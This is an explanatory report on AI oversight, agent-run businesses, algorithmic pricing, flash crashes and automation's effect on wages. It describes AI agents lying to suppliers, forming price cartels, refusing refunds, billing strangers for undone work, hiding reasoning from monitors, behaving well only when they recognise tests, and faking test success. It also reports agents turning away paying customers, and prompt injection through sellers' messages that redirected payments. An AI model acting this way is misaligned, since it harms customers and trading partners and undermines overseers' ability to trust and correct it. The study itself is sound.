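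If AI does most of the checking, people may also get worse at it. The best-known evidence is an observational study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer, doctors found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4% before.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections to interpreting the drop in detection as a loss of skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures did not decline significantly. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but it could have other causes.

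Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several. In one, high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better in mathematics practice but worse than a control group once the help was removed. A version that gave more structured guidance largely avoided this harm. In another, access to AI left programmers with a poorer grasp of an unfamiliar software library. According to *Brainrot* (2026), that experiment had 52 participants, all novices. These experiments tested how well people learned something new, and they do not show a lasting loss of skills built up over years.

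In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had used AI on logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not used it. Participants chose whether to use AI, so weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. But the users' scores with AI overstated how well they later did alone, and a company that measures its reviewers only while they are using AI would likewise overestimate how well they work without it.

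A company might let these skills decline even if it foresaw the problem. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) explains why with a mathematical model. The better the automated checker is, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it works, so the company has less reason to pay for practice. In the paper's numerical example, a company with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker is working, compared with 86.8% for a company with the worst. But the company with the best checker does no routine practice, so when its checker first fails, it detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the other company. Rebuilding skills narrows the gap to 6 points within ten periods, but this comes too late for decisions made before then.

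The percentages depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so they don't measure how often this happens. Some regulators already guard against it by requiring recent practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licenses active, and airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

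### When AI checks AI

If people cannot keep up, a company can have one AI system check another. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why this may catch fewer errors than it seems to. The argument concerns AI agents that research the safety of later AI systems, and it does not assume that the agents are trying to sabotage the work.

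Supervision fails partly because developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Current agents still make many obvious errors. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors fairly easily, but harder tasks may produce subtler ones.

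The other part is that AI systems' mistakes can be correlated. Copies of a model share their weights, and different models may share training data and methods, so they may make the same mistake for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each offer evidence that a new AI system is safe. The papers look very reassuring if they are treated as ten independent findings. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, the risk is much higher than it appears, even if no paper contains an error of its own.

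The same thing could happen in the battery maker's purchasing department. Suppose three AI checkers each miss 10% of bad orders. If their misses are independent, only 100 out of 100,000 bad orders will get past all three. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5,000 will get through. A fourth checker with the same blind spot would catch almost none of them.

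*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found that using a model from another developer as a reviewer reduces the correlation between reviewers but does not remove it. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a Claude model audited research work by GPT models and agreed with 90% of their decisions on which studies to screen in and 83% of their decisions after full review. Most disagreements in the full review arose because the auditor could not obtain the paper. However, agreement between two AI systems does not reveal errors they share, and the researchers themselves checked only small samples. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself.

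Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers also share biases. They give reasons to expect biases to be more strongly correlated among AI systems, but they don't measure this. They also note that in most fields, later experience corrects the errors reviewers miss. In an automated economy, customers would soon discover a faulty battery that three AI inspectors had approved, but it might take years for anyone to discover that a whole industry had invested in the wrong thing. If the error is about whether the AI systems themselves are safe, the discovery could come too late.

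### How far AI can help people supervise

The natural reply to Christiano is that AI can also strengthen human supervision. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the reviewing model caught far more of them than people did. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations for harmful requests. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method gets better as models improve. But the comparison with another AI classifier leaves out the cases that both missed, and detecting misuse by customers is a different task from reporting the model's own misconduct.

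Monitoring might also have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has said that its current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents that AI companies use internally. They want independent evaluators inside the companies to test whether the monitors would notice an agent that had gone rogue.

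A more ambitious approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to turn work that people cannot judge into smaller questions that they can. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they have narrowed the dispute to a point that a person can settle. This would partly answer Christiano, because a person could judge the outcome without understanding the whole factory. Bowkis and colleagues consider the approach promising but unfinished, because some of the smaller questions still need expert judgement and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

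Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended investing in this method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. By late 2026 the warning looked justified. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

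This makes it more important to examine what happens inside a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, gives an example. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, they found misaligned behaviour that the original tests had missed, at a rate of roughly 8%.

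*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One model learns to describe the activity, and a second learns to reconstruct it from the description alone. A description that leaves out too much makes for a poor reconstruction, so training favors more informative descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this, and the researchers confirmed these cases with other methods. However, the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions. Both translating models also start as copies of the model under inspection, so they could share some of its blind spots.

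Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind. Lindsey's December update says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, drew on existing research and 25 interviews with experts. It concluded that current methods largely work for today's systems, but that the features they depend on, such as reasoning in readable text, are likely to erode before newer methods are ready. Developers do not routinely track many of these features, so they could lose some oversight without noticing. The institute's *Technical primer* of 2 December 2026 still described the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. The experts interviewed for the May report disagreed about whether watching an agent's actions and blocking the suspicious ones would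 be enough to prevent harm.

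## What happens when AI systems run businesses and trade

In the supervision experiments, an AI system did one task and a person checked it. Since 2025, a few companies have let AI agents run whole businesses, with control over inventory, prices and suppliers. These businesses are tiny, but they are the most direct evidence of what happens when people hand management to AI. Pricing software and stock markets, where automated systems have interacted for years, provide older evidence on a larger scale.

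### An office shop

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Andon's staff stocked the shop and secretly played the part of the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. By Anthropic's account, the model passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount because almost every customer was staff, the model announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee, and the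 next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what caused this behavior.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went much better. Newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools, including a stock list that showed what each item had cost. They had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

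Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the boss, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. This is a small real-world case of the correlated errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

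People had to step in several times. The agents nearly agreed to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, but an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper offered someone $10 an hour to guard against shoplifters, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. After a rigged vote, the shopkeeper announced a member of staff as the new chief executive. The agents had no direct access to a payment system, so every purchase also went through a person. When Anthropic lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

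### Real shops and start-ups

Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, an AI agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios reported in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and filled shelves. Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It also did not tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF and*, a summary of Andon's own account.

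In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a lateness policy, forgotten it and needed a reminder. Many human managers would have dismissed the worker sooner. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to an SFGATE report linked by Slashdot. Andon also runs a similar café in Stockholm, and *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) described its first two weeks favorably. Andon says these businesses have no human decision-makers, but Fortune (2026) notes that it has built in protections for the workers, so people still limit what the agents can do to workers.

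Researchers have run two tests with real money to see whether agents could build a business from nothing. In one, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it began sending invoices instead, and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Most of the agents were idle for more than half of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break. The researchers cancelled the invoices and shut down the email accounts.

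Andon Labs published a stricter test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 5 December 2026. Three of the newest models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All fifteen businesses lost money, from $18 at one called Exhibit Volume to $503 at one that printed funeral programmes. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives totals of 12 sales, $826 in revenue and $2,742 in losses, before the cost of computing.

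| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by doing very little. It asked for human help 21 times, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and turned away customers who wanted to pay. Gemini 4 Neon needed less help but twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do.

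A new business with a human founder would usually also have lost money after 77 hours, so the losses alone are weak evidence about whether agents can run companies. The conversion rate is more useful. Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for typical human-run businesses. Its rate was weak but not far from ordinary performance.

### Does dishonesty pay?

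Agents do much better in simulation, where customers turn up by themselves. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts. The best score has risen by about $822 a month as new models have come out.

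Andon also reads the models' emails and reasoning. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or made up a number on purpose. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these results in September:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
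| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, made a policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes lied methodically to suppliers about what it had been paying. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these lower prices. In another, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a new supplier that it was paying the discounted price, and the new supplier matched it.

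The most honest model, GPT-6 Astra, earned the most, so an AI system does not need to lie to do well in this business. But a simulated year with Astra costs $810 in computing, compared with $104 for the dishonest GPT-6 Sol. After computing costs, Astra earns about $14,700 and Sol about $14,300, a gap smaller than the $1,074 margin of error on Astra's score. An owner who looked only at the accounts would therefore have almost no reason to choose the honest model. Within one family of models, better conduct has sometimes gone with lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and also made less money.

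The simulation has no courts, so a supplier who learns of a lie cannot sue. In one game, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Across six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

The models may also behave worse because they suspect they are in a simulation. Days before Andon published its findings, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Andon's Lukas Petersson replied that nobody has established that models reliably tell a simulation from real business. Qwen's invoices went to real people, so bad conduct also occurs outside simulations.

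### Agents trading with agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. They began forming cartels early on. Futurism describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement, bottled water rose to $3, and the model steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had planned to supply a rival with stock to control that rival's prices. Claude Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon's other business simulations.

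The cartels were unstable. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July game in which GPT-5.6 Sol and two rivals were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Over the whole set of games, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

Fast automated rivals make it less profitable to cheat on a price agreement, so high prices are easier to keep up. Suppose three machines share 300 customers a day, who all buy from the cheapest. At the agreed $2.15, each machine sells 100 bottles and makes $65. A machine that charges $2.14 sells all 300 and makes $192, so it gains $127 a day until the others react. If they take a week, it gains $889. If they then start a price war in which each machine makes only $10 a day, $55 less than under the agreement, the war has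 to last more than 16 days to wipe out that gain. But if the machines sell for ten hours a day and the others react within an hour, the gain is under $13 and a few hours of price war cancel it.

Microsoft researchers have studied larger markets in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation in which AI agents shop on behalf of customers and other agents represent businesses such as restaurants. The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each shopping agent had a request, such as a meal with particular dishes, and had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

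The strongest models came close to the best possible matches between customers and businesses when they had a good search tool. But the agents tended to take the first acceptable offer, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Several models, including GPT-4o, also sent all their payments to sellers who hid instructions in their messages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

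If the battery maker's customers bought through agents with this preference for the first offer, a supplier whose staff took an hour to approve each quote would lose orders to a faster one with worse batteries. Competition would then give companies a reason to drop human review even where it was useful. But the models in the experiment are now old, and a developer could probably train the bias away or have the shopping agent wait for several quotes.

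AI systems have begun to trade real goods on a small scale. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes how the company's experiments moved from an office fridge to a marketplace in a year.

### High prices without an agreement

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that pricing programs can sometimes reach high prices without communicating. Competition authorities would then lack the kind of evidence that a cartel leaves when it coordinates by email.

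They had two simple programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program kept a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much profit it would eventually make by charging price *a* in situation *s*, where the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. Usually it charged the price with the highest estimate, and now and then it tried one at random. After each round it updated its estimate:

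Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation]

Here α is how fast the program learns and δ is how much weight it gives future profit. The rule has no term for the rival's interests or a target price.

The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0%, the profit of ordinary competition, to 100%, the profit of a monopoly. The programs typically ended up between 70% and 90%. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in the next round, and over several rounds both prices climbed back to the old level. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then return to high prices, as members of a human cartel do. The effect was weaker with more competitors, but four firms in the main set-up still reached 56%.

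The programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle down, or 97 years at one price change an hour. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but the simulated market would have to resemble the real one. The result also depends on how the software learns. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that prices fell close to the competitive level when the programs also worked out what they would have earned at prices they had not charged.

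Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents saw past prices and sales and wrote notes to themselves, but could not contact each other. They soon charged more than the competitive price, and in their notes they often cited avoiding a price war as a reason. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the researchers added to the instructions that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. A manager who wrote such instructions could therefore raise or lower prices across a market without intending to.

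The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, which began to use automated pricing widely in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) inferred which stations had the software from sudden changes in how often and how quickly they changed their prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose by about 28% if both appeared to have adopted the software, but did not change if only one had. The rise started roughly a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the programs were slowly learning not to undercut each other. Because the researchers inferred adoption and could not inspect the software, they could not rule out other explanations, but the difference between one adopter and two is hard to explain by better forecasting alone.

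Every station owner could have switched the software off, but none had a reason to, because drivers bore the loss. This resembles Critch's production web on a very small scale, because each company is content with its own system and the harm comes from how the systems interact. A government can still respond by monitoring margins instead of searching for secret agreements.

### Half an hour in May 2010

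Stock markets were the first large markets in which machines traded mainly with machines, and they have failed as fast as those machines trade. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. A joint report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC (2010), explains what followed.

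The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The resales raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, partly because people helped carry it out.

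At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. In that time, selling pressure eased and buyers returned, and the futures price began to recover. The selling had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many automated trading programs had shut down because prices had become so abnormal, which left almost no buyers, and some shares changed hands for a cent. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss by about three o'clock. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from earlier ones. They could do this partly because share trades then took three days to settle, so the money and the shares had not yet moved.

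The selling program may not have been the main cause. American prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader near London who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. Under any of these explanations, nobody wanted the crash. The first effective response was a five-second pause that a machine triggered under a rule people had written beforehand, and no person could have understood the situation in time to order it.

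### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, an order system failed inside one company, Knight Capital, which was one of the largest traders of American shares. Knight had installed new software on the system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the signal switched on the old function on the server the technician had missed. The function no longer kept count of what it had already bought and sold, so it kept sending orders.

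According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the system was supposed to fill 212 customer orders, but in 45 minutes it made about four million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with unwanted positions of several billion dollars. Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails had mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then suspected the new software and made matters worse by removing it from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old function to run on all eight.

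Knight's own staff finally stopped the system. The people in charge of the company knew the system was theirs, had the authority to shut it down, and had a strong reason to do so because the company bore the losses. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to sell most of its positions at a loss of more than $460 million. Because the trades did not settle immediately, Knight had time to find a buyer for the positions and then raise $400 million from investors. Knight lost its independence within a year, but the wider market was little affected.

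### When the neighbours are automated too

The experiments suggest that an AI agent can now do much of a small shop's routine buying and selling, and that owners can improve its performance with better tools and procedures. It still overlooks laws, gives in to pushy customers and handles unfamiliar situations badly. In small markets, agents sometimes collude, depending on the model and its instructions.

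Whether these results carry over to an automated economy depends on how many people still work in the organizations around each firm. The onion contract fell through because an employee outside the business happened to know the law. Knight's losses fell on investors who could replace its management. If the supplier, the bank and the auditor are also automated, fewer people could notice a problem. But mistakes could also become rarer, because automated partners might check each other's prices and contracts more thoroughly than people do. No experiment has yet had enough automated firms trading for long enough to show which effect would be stronger.

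If thousands of companies used the same AI model, an update could change how a whole industry behaved overnight, for better or worse. Claude Opus 5 joined cartels in every one of its games, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The current tests cover a handful of models and a few dozen runs. They also don't show what would happen after years of competition, when weaker firms had gone bankrupt and the survivors were those whose software was best at making money by any means that customers and governments failed to punish.

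Trading on a stock exchange is also unusually easy to stop and reverse. All trades pass through a few places, a five-second pause does almost no harm, and an exchange can cancel a sale before it settles. By contrast, nobody can cancel a mine that automated battery makers have ordered and paid for, or safely pause the supply of electricity while engineers look for the fault. Factories take years to build, which leaves much more time to notice a mistake than Knight had, but that time helps only if someone can still recognise the mistake and has the authority to act on it.

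## What full automation does to wages and labour's share of income

The battery maker's workers have some power over the company because it can't make cells without them. It has to pay them, and other companies then compete for what they spend. Across an economy, the labour share roughly measures this economic weight. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put its long-run level at about 60%. If machines did all the work, the share could fall close to zero, but that would not by itself mean that wages fell.

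### How easily machines replace people

Economists often describe how an economy combines people and machines with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how strongly companies change their mix of machines and workers when the relative price changes. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers and companies use about 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use about 15% more, it is 1.5.

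Suppose competition pays each input what one more unit of it adds to output. Then

capital income / labour income = (a/(1 − a))·(K/L)^r

When the elasticity is below 1, r is negative, so capital's share falls as machines accumulate. A plant with more machines than operators, for example, gains little from another machine and a lot from another operator. When the elasticity is above 1, r is positive and capital's share rises, because extra machines can do much of what the operators did.

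A hypothetical economy starts with a labour share of 60% (a = 0.4, with K and L both set to 1), and its capital per worker then rises 1,000-fold while technology stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output | Wages | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 2.8 times as high | 99.9% |
| 1 | 16 times | 16 times | 60% |
| 1.5 | 97 times | 21 times | 13% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 401 times | unchanged | 0.15% |

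At an elasticity of 1.5, r is 1/3. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so the ratio of capital income to labour income rises tenfold, from 0.67 to 6.7, and labour's share falls to 13%. Wages still rise 21-fold because output grows so much. At an elasticity of 0.5, workers receive almost all income, but their wages rise less than threefold because there is nobody to run most of the new machines.

Workers would be much richer in the economy where they have less influence. Their wages could rise every year while their influence shrank, because the owners' income would grow ten times as much as theirs.

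### The last tasks

The formula takes the elasticity as given, but AI could change it by doing work that machines couldn't do before. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, work consists of many small tasks, and machines take over those that need the least computing first. A machine is a perfect substitute for a worker in any task it can do. But the economy needs all the tasks, and extra output from one is a poor substitute for missing output from another.

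The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to a hypothetical economy with 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines, where each machine does as much as one worker. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. Output and wages are relative to an economy where machines can do none of the tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines on each | Workers on each remaining task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
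|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80 | 12.5 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 90 | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 100 | 10 | – | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation benefits workers for a long time, because each task that machines take over lets people concentrate on the tasks only people can do. Workers are still scarce when there are five on each human task and 12.5 machines on each automated one. Once 91 tasks are automated, there are about as many workers on each human task as machines on each of the others. Workers are then no longer scarce, and any further automation sends some of them back to compete directly with machines. From that point a worker earns what a machine earns. Wages have fallen back to their starting level even though nine tasks still need people, and most of that fall happens as the last ten of the 91 tasks are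 automated.

This example fixes the number of machines, whereas real companies build more of them when automation makes them profitable. More machines make workers scarce again and push wages up. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, which they simulate in four scenarios:

- In business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never run out of tasks to take over. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep pace.
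- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes.
- In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the "bout of automation", machines quickly take over a large share of tasks (office work, for example) but a long tail remains. Wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine, when the economy has built enough machines to make people scarce again.

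After wages collapse in the two AGI scenarios, they stagnate while output settles at 18% growth a year. Wages need not collapse if some tasks always remain unautomated. With the parameters in these simulations, long-run wages grow as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9%. Wages can therefore rise under fairly rapid automation, but slightly faster automation can stop them from rising.

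### What the collapse depends on

The most important assumption is that human work has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh assume this because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If complexity has no limit, and tasks become rarer slowly enough as they get more complex, wages can rise indefinitely.

New kinds of jobs have historically replaced old ones, but Korinek and Suh argue that this need not continue, because new jobs recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI model was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading the result and judging it. Machines that can do each of those things can do the new job from the day it appears. This argument seems right for full automation, but it is less convincing for the decades before, when a new job could easily include a task that machines still do badly.

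The collapse also assumes that society lets machines do everything they can. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers as jobs that people may want to keep human, and enough such jobs would keep wages growing. They also simulate a government that slows automation from year 14 of the baseline scenario to make wages rise as fast as possible. Wages do keep rising, but the economy eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

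The main model omits two effects that would move wages in opposite directions. It holds the productivity of machines and workers constant, but if AI also automates research, productivity can rise quickly enough to lift wages even after they have collapsed to what a machine earns. It also leaves out inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land and minerals. When Korinek and Suh assume these inputs earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. They did not combine the two effects in one model, so it remains open whether wages end up high or low. Either way, labour's share of income falls towards zero in the AGI scenarios unless something stops capital from accumulating.

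### Rising is not the same as reaching 100%

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay Philip Trammell wrote with Patel, argues that full automation would push capital's share of income towards 100%. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that the accumulation of capital makes inequality grow without limit. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines and workers have complemented each other. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence for the United States that capital does not easily replace labour. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. But once robots can do everything, including building more robots, an extra machine no longer needs an extra worker, and people's incomes depend mainly on who owns the capital.

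The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise but disputes that it will reach 100%. That would require, he says, either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital grow without bound. Capital grows only while it earns enough to replace what wears out and to reward savers for waiting. The rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for people also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, capital has to earn 33% a year, however much of it there already is. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

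In the 1,000-fold example, with an elasticity of 1.5, the return on capital falls to about a fifth of its original level by the end. If machines first earned 15% a year, they would end up earning about 3%, too little to replace the ones that wear out. Nobody would build that many without much better technology. Korinek and Suh's automated economy meets Albrecht's condition, but only because they assume that capital produces half its own value every year. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself, which cannot be determined from the elasticity.

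If machines are perfect substitutes for labour, a worker in the production function above is still worth as much as the machines that could do the same job, and wages simply stop rising. Albrecht, who considers the same case, is also too pessimistic in saying that labour becomes worthless.

Whether capital's share of income stops at 80% or reaches 100% matters less for control than for policy, because even in Albrecht's intermediate case workers would receive 20% of income instead of 60%. On policy, Trammell and Patel want a global, progressive tax on capital. Albrecht replies that savers would respond by saving less, so companies would have fewer machines and pay lower wages. That objection matters only while wages are still a substantial part of people's income.

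### Comparative advantage

A common reply to fears about automation is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose a robot at the battery maker can assemble 100 battery packs or answer 50 customer emails an hour, while a person can assemble five packs or answer 25 emails. The robot is better at both, but the company loses two packs for each email the robot answers and only a fifth of a pack for each one the person answers. So the company does best if the robot assembles packs and the person answers emails.

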